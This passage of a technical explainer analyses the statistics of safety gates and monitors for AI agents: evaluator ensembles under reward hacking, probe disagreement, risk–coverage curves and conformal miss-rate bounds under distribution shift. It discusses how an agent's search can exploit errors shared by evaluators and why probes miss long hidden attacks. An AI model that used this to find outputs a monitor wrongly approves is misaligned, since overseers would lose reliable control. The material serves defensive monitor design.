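An agent that keeps rewriting a blocked command, or a user who keeps rephrasing a jailbreak, is searching for a version that the gate will approve. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a similar search, in which a system generates K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score from m evaluators. Suppose each evaluator's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors on the same candidate is ρ. If the evaluators have no constant offsets from one another, then

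variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

expected disagreement (s²) = σ² × (m − 1)(1 − ρ) / m.

The variance of the evaluators' mean and the expected disagreement among them always add up to σ², the variance of a single evaluator. With five evaluators and a correlation of 0.5, 60% of that variance remains in the mean and 40% appears as disagreement. At a correlation of 0.9, 92% remains in the mean and 8% appears as disagreement.

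The search can exploit only the error in the evaluators' mean score. Let v be the variance of that error. For errors that are normally distributed or have tails no heavier, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average score of the winner among K candidates exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. With σ = 1 and K = 1,000, the bound is 1.66 for five independent evaluators and 2.88 for five with a correlation of 0.5. As more evaluators are added, the bound falls toward zero if they are independent, but only toward 2.63 if the correlation stays at 0.5.

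Searching for candidates with a high mean score need not increase disagreement among the evaluators. If their errors are jointly normal with equal variances and correlations, the error in the mean is independent of the differences between evaluators, so selecting a candidate for its high mean does not change the expected disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, particularly those with different pretraining, but the search targeted only one reward model, so the others could expose its errors. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some monitors out of any loop in which an agent can learn what passes.

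Afrin and Shihab's measurements on real evaluators are small in scale. In one, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators. The panel may be better than that, because the measurement treats another model's scores as the truth, and Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error shared by every evaluator. Imperfect labels can inflate any estimate of shared error in the same way.

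In another test, five evaluators chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems with known exact answers. The average panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single evaluator, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including a penalty for disagreement, reliably picked better answers than the plain mean. The small model that wrote the attempts got only 3% of them right, so the test could have missed modest differences.

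### Building in distance from the data

All these ensembles depend on members happening to differ where the training data provide little information. A Gaussian process probe models the uncertainty there directly. In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) start with a prior distribution over classifiers and use a formula to update it on labelled examples, so they don't need to train separate members. The probe gives a normal distribution over the logit for each new activation, with a larger variance when the examples provide less information about that input.

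The amount that one example reveals depends on c, the cosine of the angle between its activation and the new one, after appending a coordinate of 1 to both. If the prior variance is v, a single example with no noise in its label reduces the variance to

v(1 − c²).

The variance falls to zero for an activation in the same direction and stays at v for a perpendicular one.

This would help in the "explosive" example, where the training activations were (3, 1) and (−3, −1) and every seed missed a harmful request at (−3, 1). With the extra coordinate, the request becomes (−3, 1, 1). Its squared length is 11, of which 3.6 lies outside the span of the training activations. However many copies of the two training activations the probe sees, it keeps about a third (3.6/11) of the prior variance for this request and almost none for a familiar one, so a gate could escalate the request on that basis.

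The method has the same limitations as the distance ‖x⊥‖. It ignores an activation's length, and with enough examples this version of the probe has no uncertainty left in any direction they cover. If the language model gives a harmful and a harmless request nearly the same activation, no measure of distance will separate them.

Wang, Ku and colleagues tested Gaussian process probes on image models. In one experiment, they compared a Gaussian process probe with a bootstrap ensemble of 100 linear probes on randomly assigned labels, for which the correct probability was 0.5. With eight or more examples, the ensemble gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and its confidence was higher after two examples than after more. The Gaussian process probe's predictions centred on 0.5 as its confidence rose.

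It also detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best of the established methods tested. But the unfamiliar images were random noise, and telling noise from a photograph is much easier than telling a long prompt with a hidden attack from one without.

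## What does a risk–coverage curve show about a gate?

Seed disagreement, bootstrap disagreement and a Gaussian process's variance all measure how far to trust a verdict. A developer can compare them by escalating the least trusted cases first and counting the errors among the rest.

### Selective coverage and selective risk

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a classifier f, which gives a verdict, and a selection function g, which determines whether to use that verdict. In a gate, f approves or vetoes, and the gate abstains by escalating.

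On n labelled cases, let gᵢ be 1 if the gate decides case i and 0 if it escalates, and let ℓᵢ be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

selective coverage = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

selective risk = (ℓ₁g₁ + ℓ₂g₂ + … + ℓₙgₙ) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

Suppose a gate decides 800 of 1,000 cases, escalates the other 200, and gets 16 of its decisions wrong. Its selective coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 16/800, or 2%. The escalated cases don't affect the risk, however badly the gate would have handled them.

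Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, build the selection function from a confidence score and a threshold, and the gate decides only when the score reaches the threshold. Moving the threshold traces the risk–coverage curve. For the same 1,000 cases, it might run like this:

| Cases decided | Wrong | Selective coverage | Selective risk | Error rate among the cases just added |
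|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 800 | 16 | 80% | 2% | 3.7% |
| 950 | 57 | 95% | 6% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% | 46% |

Selective risk is an average over everything the gate decides, so it can make a loose threshold look better than it is. Loosening the threshold to go from 800 decisions to 950 raises the risk only from 2% to 6%, but 41 of the 150 added decisions (27%) are wrong. A developer who chooses a threshold from such a curve also has to allow for sampling error, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give a procedure for doing so.

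### Ranking the same verdicts by different scores

To compare confidence scores fairly, the developer uses the same verdicts for each score, such as those of the ensemble's mean, and changes only the order in which cases are escalated. Otherwise an ensemble could have a better curve just because its mean is more accurate, regardless of how well agreement works as a confidence score.

The spread s ranks cases with low disagreement as most trustworthy. The mean score gives a margin of |2p̄ − 1|, which is 0 at p̄ = 0.5 and 1 at p̄ = 0 or 1, and a single probe gives |2p₁ − 1|. If the gate's verdict changes at a score other than 0.5, the margin should be the distance from that score. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes another option, averaging each ensemble member's confidence in its own verdict. This average can be high even when the members disagree.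 For example, two probes that output 0.02 and 0.98 give opposite verdicts, but their average confidence is 0.98.

Disagreement among the probes needs to be compared with a single probe's score because it may provide no additional information, as Abe and colleagues found for image classifiers. If one probe's margin produces an equally low risk–coverage curve, the other four probes don't improve the decision to escalate.

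Simple baselines often perform well. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared a network's highest class probability with the variance across repeated runs in which dropout switched off random units. The two risk–coverage curves were nearly identical on CIFAR. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% using the highest class probability and more than 20% using the variance. Dropout variance differs from seed disagreement but has the same purpose.

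Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They trained five networks with different random initializations and built a three-way gate that suggests no biopsy, recommends a biopsy or refers the image to a radiologist. Mutual information ranked errors less well than either the variance across the networks or the highest class probability. Because the variance also measures disagreement, this result counts only against mutual information as a way of measuring it.

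Some apparent evidence for the value of disagreement is based on a different measure. *DEGRE*, by Hong, Bach and colleagues, trains a small network to decide which medical images an ensemble should refer to an expert, and reports that this cut the average area under the risk–coverage curve by 68.2%. The abstract describes the network's inputs as confidence and disagreement, but the formula for disagreement is the entropy of the mean prediction. In a yes-or-no task, five members that all output 0.5 would get the maximum value despite agreeing exactly. The entropy in such a task depends only on how far the mean is from 0.5, so it adds no information about the spread of the members' predictions.

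### Fifteen prompts in place of fifteen seeds

Weng, Li and Martin (2026) compared all three kinds of score on a safety task in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They asked seven models that read both images and text whether inputs from two benchmarks were safe, using 15 wordings of the question. The standard deviation of an input's 15 scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark.

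In all 14 model-benchmark pairs, the 10% of inputs with the most spread among probes had a higher error rate than the 10% with the least. For Qwen3-VL-4B on HoliSafe-Bench, the rates were 51% and 15%.

Weng and colleagues then used the mean score for every verdict and changed only which inputs to drop. They counted how often each signal left the fewest errors:

| Where on the curve | Spread across prompts | Entropy of the mean score | One prompt's margin |
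|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 50–100% coverage | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Average over 90–100% coverage | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| At 95% coverage | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| At 90% coverage | 6 | 8 | 0 |

So a signal can be clearly associated with errors and still be a poor choice for ranking them. One likely reason is that the spread leaves out the uncertainty in each score, which the entropy of the mean includes. An input that gets 0.5 from every prompt has zero spread, so a gate that ranked by spread alone would rank it among the most confident.

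The single prompt's poor result is less informative because a better prompt could have done better. Weng and colleagues chose the prompt by its loss on training data, and for two of the seven models the chosen prompt ranked inputs worse than chance. The comparison between spread and entropy doesn't have this problem, since both use all 15 scores. Rewording a prompt also changes what the model reads, unlike changing a probe's seed, so these results don't settle how seed spread would perform.

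### Unanimous votes cannot rank themselves

If the gate counts hard votes, five probes can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the curve has at most three points. Suppose all five agree on 800 of the 1,000 cases and are wrong on 16 of them, split 4–1 on 120 cases with 24 majority errors, and split 3–2 on 80 cases with 40 majority errors. The gate can then operate at 80% coverage with 2% risk, 92% with 4.3%, or 100% with 8%.

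An operator who needs a risk of 1% can't reach it by changing the threshold, because the 16 errors have the same 5–0 vote as the 784 correct verdicts. Escalating some of the 800 at random would leave the expected risk at 2%. Adding probes helps only if at least one of them disagrees with the first five on a case they got wrong.

The probes' scores can sometimes separate cases that their votes cannot. The probes that learned the word "explosive" scored a harmful request without the word at 0.018 and the harmless training prompts at 0.007. Every probe votes safe on both, but a cut-off of 0.01 would escalate the harmful request. This works only when wrong verdicts happen to score closer to the voting threshold than correct ones.

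Ties of this kind are common. In half of Weng and colleagues' 14 pairs, the 10% of inputs with the least spread had a disagreement rate that rounded to 0.000. Between 15% and 30% of the verdicts on those inputs were wrong.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found the same pattern in repeated answers from a single language model. One signal they tested, semantic entropy, is the entropy of ten sampled answers to a question, grouped by meaning. It is zero when all ten mean the same thing. With Qwen3-4B on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, many correct and many incorrect answers tied at zero. The resulting curves can have a risk floor. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based signals could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the model abstained on nearly every question.

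Phillips and colleagues broke these ties with a probe. They trained a logistic regression to predict, from the activation just before the answer begins, whether the answer would be correct. They then combined its output with the semantic entropy in a second logistic regression. To compare signals, they used the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the area under the curve minus the area a perfect ranking would give. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the excess area was 0.094 with semantic entropy alone, 0.066 with the probe alone and 0.046 with both.

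The combination beat semantic entropy alone in 7 of 12 cases across four models and three sets of questions, so it was not reliably better. For Ministral 8B on medical questions, adding the probe worsened the excess area from 0.161 to 0.271. Each test set had about 150 questions, so the smaller differences could be noise. The probe helps when it has learned something that repeated answers don't reveal. It often had not learned anything of that kind on the medical questions, where the models got at most about a quarter right.

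### When unanimity does guarantee a correct verdict

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that a gate can avoid all errors by requiring unanimity, under strong conditions. The labels must contain no noise, and the true rule must belong to the class of classifiers being considered. The gate must also compare the predictions of every classifier in that class that fits the training data perfectly, and return a prediction only when they all agree. The true rule is then one of these classifiers, so a unanimous prediction cannot be wrong. No other strategy that guarantees zero error can return a prediction in more cases.

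For linear classifiers, a gate can apply this rule without listing every classifier that fits the training data. It labels the new case safe, adds it to the training set, and checks whether some linear classifier still fits everything. It then repeats the check with the case labelled unsafe. If both checks succeed, two classifiers that fit the training data perfectly disagree about the case, so the gate must abstain.

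Many activation probes would do very badly on this test. If there are fewer training texts than activation dimensions, and the new activation and the training activations are linearly independent, a linear classifier can fit all the training labels along with either label for the new activation. The gate would have to escalate every such case, including those where probes from five seeds agree to three decimal places.

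El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that for some distributions, any learner of linear classifiers that must make zero errors has to reject every input. Their guarantee is therefore of little direct use for a probe gate, but it shows that proving zero error would require much more than five probes agreeing.

### What the area under the curve leaves out

Researchers often summarize the curve by its area, abbreviated AURC. If rᵢ is the error rate among the i most trusted cases, then

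AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

A smaller area is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that the area is the expected risk of a gate whose target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. A real gate has one operating point. If its reviewers can take only a tenth of the traffic, it must cover at least 90%, so its risk at 10% or 50% coverage is irrelevant but still contributes to the area. The spread had the fewest errors in only two of Weng and colleagues' 14 pairs over the wider range of coverage, but in six at exactly 90%.

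Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, have another objection. An error at rank k counts in rₖ and in every later term, so it adds

(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

to the area. With 1,000 cases, an error on the most trusted case adds about 11 times as much as one on the 500th. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors at each threshold by all n cases instead of by the cases decided, which they call the generalized risk. In the 1,000-case example, it is 16/1,000, or 1.6%, at the threshold where the selective risk is 2%. The area under this new curve, the AUGRC, is the average share of all cases that end as undetected errors. An error on the most trusted case then adds only twice as much as one on the 500th.

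For yes-or-no errors, the new area has a simple form. If a is the accuracy at full coverage and A is the probability that a random correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, then

AUGRC = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2.

The example gate has accuracy a = 0.92, so a perfect ranking would give an AUGRC of 0.0032 and a random one 0.04. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers the AUGRC, but not always the AURC. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a method that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors had the worse AURC because a few of its 446 errors were confident ones, on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. Switching to the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

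The AURC weighs confident errors heavily because it divides by a small number of cases at strict thresholds, so a few mislabelled examples can dominate the result. A safety engineer might want heavy weights on these errors, since they pass every strict threshold, but the AURC's weights don't reflect a judgment about harm. Traub and colleagues do not object to selective risk at a single chosen threshold, from which the person who receives an approval can learn how often such verdicts are wrong.

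Neither area distinguishes misses from false vetoes if it counts every error equally. If 10 of 1,000 actions are unsafe, a gate that approves everything has 100% coverage and a risk of 1%, but misses all 10. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing other loss functions because plain accuracy often fails when one class is rare.

A single selective risk can combine very different error rates, as Sadib and colleagues' counts show. If a suggestion of no biopsy counts as an approval and a recommended biopsy as a veto, their gate approved 443 of 5,000 images, vetoed 3,000 and escalated 1,557, so its selective coverage was 69%. It made 162 errors, a selective risk of 4.7%. Of these, 14 were misses among 3,574 malignant nodules, a miss rate of 0.4%, and 148 were false vetoes among 1,426 benign nodules, a false-veto rate of 10.4%.

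The curve also depends on the test population. About 71% of those nodules were malignant. If only 5% were, and the gate kept the same decision and error rates within each class, it would decide 42% of cases with a selective risk of 23%. A real change of population can also change those rates. When Sadib and colleagues applied the same gate to a second dataset without adjusting it, the share of images sent to a radiologist rose from 31% to 84%. Escalating more is the safe response to unfamiliar images, but the original curve did not show that the workload would rise.

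Even within one population, the average can hide a group for which the gate does badly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstention can widen gaps between groups, so a developer should plot a separate curve for each important kind of case.

### The least a gate can escalate

A gate with an inaccurate classifier must escalate some minimum share of cases to be safe, whatever confidence score it uses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a formula for that minimum. Let μ be the base risk, the average loss if the gate decided every case. Let α be the target for the selective risk, M the largest possible loss on one case, and p the share of cases the gate decides.

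If the gate meets its target, the decided cases contribute at most αp to the base risk. The escalated cases contribute at most M(1 − p), since none of them can have a loss above M. Therefore

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p),

and solving for the share escalated gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

In one of Kotte's examples, a language model with 72 billion parameters extracts names from news text. Its base risk was 0.24, the target was 0.10, and a complete failure counted as 1. To meet the target, the system must abstain on at least (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 15.6%, of inputs. For a model with 3 billion parameters and a base risk of 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%.

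A gate escalates the minimum number of cases only if every case it escalates is an error. In the 1,000-case example, the base risk is 8%, so a target of 2% requires escalating at least 0.06/0.98, or 6.1%, of cases. A perfect ranking would reach the target by escalating 62 cases, all of them errors. The example gate escalated 200 to reach the same risk, 138 more than the minimum, because its ranking is imperfect. A better confidence score could reduce that difference, but lowering the minimum requires more accurate verdicts.

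The minimum share of cases a gate must escalate depends on the base risk in the cases it receives, so a shift in the data can raise that minimum sharply. Kramár and colleagues' averaged linear probe missed 99% of long attacks. A gate using that probe's verdicts would have to escalate at least 0.89/0.90, or 98.9%, of long attacks to be wrong on no more than 10% of the ones it decides.

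## What does a conformal guarantee promise, and when does it fail?

A risk–coverage curve shows how the gate performed at each threshold on one labelled sample. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold by a rule that bounds an error rate on new cases, regardless of how accurate the probe is, provided the new cases resemble the labelled ones.

### Split conformal prediction

Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the method in a 2005 book that Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, call the definitive reference. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of n labelled cases that played no part in the training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the steps:

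1. Compute a nonconformity score for each calibration case. It should be high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability, and a common choice is one minus that probability.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. Let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the developer will tolerate.
3. For a new case, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one.
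4. Put every label with a score of at most q into the prediction set.

The prediction set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is the set's conformal coverage. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. The new case's true-label score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when ranked with the n calibration scores. The set omits the true label only if that score is above q, and at most a share α of the positions are above q. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

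With two labels, the prediction set translates directly into a gate's decision. If p is the probe's score for danger, the safe label has a nonconformity score of p and the unsafe label has 1 − p. Suppose q comes out at 0.8:

| Probe's score p | Prediction set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Safe | Approve |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Safe and unsafe | Escalate |
| Above 0.8 | Unsafe | Veto |

If q is below 0.5, the set is empty for scores in the middle. The gate should escalate those cases too, since neither label fits the calibration data.

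This coverage averages over both labels, so, like selective risk, it can look good even when the gate misses every unsafe case, if unsafe cases are rare. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to fix this by calibrating each label separately. The threshold for the unsafe label then comes only from unsafe calibration cases, so the coverage holds among unsafe cases and α bounds the miss rate.

### Ninety-nine unsafe cases

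Suppose a developer has 99 unsafe calibration cases and will tolerate a miss rate of 5%. Then q is the 95th-lowest nonconformity score, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Since the nonconformity score is 1 − p, that score belongs to the case with the fifth-lowest suspicion score p. The gate may approve a new case only if its suspicion score is below that case's.

When a new unsafe case is ranked by score with the 99 calibration cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In the lowest five places, its score is below the fifth-lowest calibration score, so the gate has a 5% chance of missing it. If the fifth-lowest calibration score were 0.02, the gate would not approve the branch deletion, which had a mean score of 0.034, however closely the five probes agreed.

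That 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases, and the developer has only one calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, a result they credit to Vovk. Here it implies that the true miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95, which has a mean of 5%. About 44% of calibration sets leave the miss rate above 5%, and one in twenty leaves it at 9% or higher. The developer can't tell from the calibration data whether the miss rate is high, because exactly four of the 99 cases fall below the threshold in every calibration set. With 999 unsafe cases, one in twenty calibration sets would leave a miss rate of about 6.2% or more.

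### Bounding other losses

A miss that deletes a scratch file does less harm than one that deletes a production database. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from yes-or-no errors to any loss with a known maximum B. The developer loosens the threshold as far as possible while

(total loss on the calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added B accounts for the largest possible loss on the new case. If every miss counts as 1, B is 1, and four misses among 99 calibration cases give (4 + 1)/100 = 5%, the same threshold as before. If approving the deletion of a scratch file counts as 0.1, the calibration set can include up to 40 such approvals, provided it contains no worse errors.

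This guarantee also holds only on average. In one of the paper's tests, the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that an image model missed, and the target was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the mean loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded the target, even though the average met it.

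The proof also requires that making the gate stricter never increases the loss on any case. Misses meet this requirement because tightening the gate never adds unsafe approvals. However, tightening can increase the unsafe share of approvals, for example from 2% (two of 100 approved cases) to 10% (one of ten). Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that violates the requirement, and show that their procedure's expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Replacing each case's loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold restores the guarantee, but can make the gate very conservative.

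*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by bounding a different quantity. Its gate uses a single score to decide whether to send a language model's answer, withhold it or escalate it. An answer counts as a loss only if it is bad and the gate sends it, and the average covers all answers, sent or not, as in Traub and colleagues' generalized risk. This loss does fall as the gate tightens. But if the gate sends only 2% of answers, a 1% bound allows half of those to be bad.

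### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold its method returns has a true risk of at most α. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, and it accepts the threshold only if it rejects that hypothesis.

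For misses, a suitable p-value is the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly 5%. With 99 unsafe cases:

| Misses at this threshold | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 0.265 |
| 4 | 0.445 |

If δ is 5%, a threshold passes only if it produces at most one miss. With a fine grid of candidates, the gate can so approve up to about the second-lowest unsafe score instead of the fifth-lowest. Its average miss rate falls to about 2%, and only about 4% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true miss rate is above 5%. The gate also escalates more cases.

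Testing many thresholds normally creates many chances to accept a bad one. Learn then Test can avoid this by testing them in an order fixed beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can return a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ, so no further correction is needed. The method also works for losses that can rise as the gate tightens, including selective risk.

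If the strictest candidate fails, the method returns no threshold. At these settings, this always happens with fewer than 59 unsafe cases, because even zero errors on 58 cases gives a p-value above 0.05.

### Calibrating a disagreement score

None of these proofs uses any property of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. If each case had a random suspicion score between 0 and 1, the fifth-lowest of 99 scores would be about 0.05. The gate would approve about 5% of unsafe cases, as guaranteed, but only about 5% of safe ones.

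A developer can therefore calibrate a seed ensemble's disagreement like any other score. The developer can, for example, define suspicion as the ensemble's mean score plus twice the standard deviation, which is 0.054 for the branch deletion, and set the cut-off from unsafe calibration cases. This cut-off has a known error rate, unlike a generic one such as the 0.05 in lmprobe's guide. The developer must choose the factor of two without looking at the calibration data. Kotte proves that a combination of several scores keeps the guarantee if its formula is fixed in advance or learned from separate data.

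Suppose instead that suspicion is the standard deviation alone, and that the members are fully trained logistic regressions with an L2 penalty. The members are then identical, so every case has a spread of zero. The fifth-lowest unsafe score is also zero, and no new case can score below it, so the gate meets the 5% bound only because it never approves anything. Breaking ties at random would turn this into the noise gate, which approves 5% of cases, whether or not they are safe.

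In a less extreme example, suspicion is the number of probes, out of five, that vote unsafe. The gate can approve cases with no unsafe votes only if at most four of the 99 calibration cases are missed by all five probes. In the earlier beta-binomial example with a correlation of 0.5, all five probes missed 2.4% of unsafe cases, so about 90% of calibration sets would allow approvals. If the five probes were identical and each missed 10%, only about 2.5% of calibration sets would allow them. Calibration can catch these shared misses because it uses labels.

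A valid gate can approve more cases when its score ranks them better. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) compared several confidence scores for the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to school science questions. With a target error rate of 10%, a score based on the probability of the chosen answer let the model answer 84.9% of questions, while a linear probe trained to predict correctness let it answer 5.0%. Error rates exceeded the target in 10% to 11% of trials with either score, so answering far fewer questions did not make violations noticeably rarer.

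Salem and colleagues blame the probe's poorly calibrated confidence. But a threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so the more likely cause is that the probe put too many wrong answers among its most confident ones.

### A good average and a badly served group

Suppose 95% of unsafe cases are short requests and 5% are attacks hidden in long documents. A gate that stops all the short requests but approves all the hidden attacks misses exactly 5% of unsafe cases. It meets a 5% target while offering no protection against the hidden attacks. Angelopoulos and Bates note that guaranteeing coverage for every individual input is impossible in general.

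A developer can make the guarantee hold within groups that the gate can recognize in use, such as prompts above a certain length, by calibrating each group separately. But this splits scarce data. At a 5% target, the gate can't approve anything in a group with fewer than 19 unsafe calibration cases, even under a guarantee that holds only on average.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) calibrates a threshold for each group and applies the strictest one to everybody. With one standard statistical bound and a controlled shift between groups, this reduced the share of runs that exceeded the error target from 11–30% to 0–7%. But at a target of 10%, the share of cases on which the system could decide fell from 62% to 2%. The hardest group set the threshold, and each group had only 200 calibration cases. Without a statistical bound, applying the strictest group threshold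 still exceeded the target in 20–23% of runs.

### How far a shift can raise the miss rate

The groups in a calibration set can also become more or less common in deployment, and new groups can appear. The calibration and deployment cases are then no longer exchangeable. There is a simple bound on how much this can weaken the guarantee.

Let P be the distribution of unsafe cases during calibration and Q their distribution in use. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, as *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it. For a fixed threshold t, "the suspicion score is below t" is one such event, so

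Q(score < t) ≤ P(score < t) + d.

The left side is the miss rate in use. The first term on the right is at most 5% when averaged over calibration sets, so the average miss rate in use is at most 5% + d. If the distance d is 0.2, this bound is 25%. A shift can reach the bound. Suppose the gate misses 5 of every 100 unsafe cases, and a new attack that always scores below the threshold replaces 20 of the 95 cases it used to stop. The gate then misses 25 of every 100.

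The bound can be tighter because the gate uses only the suspicion score, and two sets of prompts that differ in language and topic may still produce the same scores. It is also enough to compare how often each set's scores fall below each possible threshold. The largest difference between those two frequencies, across all thresholds, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves conformal bounds based on this distance, which is never larger than the total variation distance and often much smaller.

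Even the tighter distance can be large for real probes. At the same threshold, Kramár and colleagues' averaged linear probe had a miss rate 85 percentage points higher on long attacks than on short ones, so the two sets of scores are at least 0.85 apart by either distance. If a gate were calibrated to miss 5% of short attacks, the upper bound on its miss rate for long attacks would be at least 90%, which is too high to be useful.

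The distance is also hard to estimate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that estimating total variation is impractical without the two probability densities. Directly comparing the scores of unsafe cases requires labelled unsafe cases from actual use, and a developer with enough of those could recalibrate on them instead.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

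Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Their method weights each calibration case by w(x), the probability density of its input in use divided by its density during calibration, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores. Unlabelled traffic is enough to estimate this ratio, and an error that multiplies every weight by the same constant does not change the threshold.

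Suppose the 99 unsafe calibration cases are 90 short attacks and nine long ones, but half the unsafe cases in use are long. Each short case gets a weight of 0.55 and each long case 5.5, so both groups add up to 49.5. The rule from conformal risk control becomes

(weight of the missed calibration cases + weight of the new case) / (weight of all the cases) ≤ 5%.

For a new short case, the total weight is 99.55, and 5% of that is 4.98. The new case uses 0.55, which leaves room for up to eight missed short cases but no missed long ones. For a new long case, the total is 104.5, and 5% of that is 5.2. The case's own weight of 5.5 exceeds this limit, so the gate can't approve any long case, whatever its score. Nine long examples are too few to support a 5% bound for a group that makes up half the unsafe cases in deployment.

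The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much data remains after weighting, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 33, so the 99 weighted cases give a threshold about as stable as 33 equally weighted cases would.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target coverage of 90%. The ordinary version covered 90.2% of unshifted test points but only 82.2% after they changed the mix of inputs. Weighting with the true density ratio raised average coverage to 90.8%, though coverage varied more from trial to trial.

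The method requires overlap, meaning that any input that can occur in use must also have been possible during calibration. Otherwise its weight would be infinite. If calibration included only short prompts, for example, no weighting could make them represent long ones. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) explicitly assumes a limit on the density ratio. It also does not count a policy of escalating everything as certified, although such a policy would trivially meet any error target.

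Covariate shift also assumes that the probability of harm for a given input stays the same. If a developer calibrates on companies that keep backups of their branches and deploys to companies that don't, identical activations come with a different probability of harm. The density ratio is still 1 everywhere, so reweighting has no effect.

### Weights for an unknown drift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2023, take a different approach that doesn't require knowing the density ratio. The developer fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. If the weights lie between 0 and 1, the loss of coverage is at most

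(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes when calibration case i and the new case swap places. If the cases are independent and the distributions of case i and the new case are a distance e apart, dᵢ is at most 2e − e².

Suppose a developer has 100 current unsafe cases and 900 old ones at a distance of 0.2 from them. For the old cases, dᵢ is at most 0.36. With equal weights, the miss rate could exceed its target by up to 32 percentage points. Reducing the weight of each old case to 0.05 cuts that to 11 points and leaves an effective sample size of about 206. Dropping the old cases removes this excess but leaves only 100 cases. In practice, nobody knows the distances, so the developer has to guess how quickly old cases become misleading.

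Barber and colleagues' method keeps its full guarantee if the data are exchangeable. Weighting by an estimated density ratio can lose coverage even on exchangeable data if the estimate is wrong. Neither method helps when a new kind of attack appears suddenly and doesn't resemble the calibration cases.

### Group thresholds under domain shift

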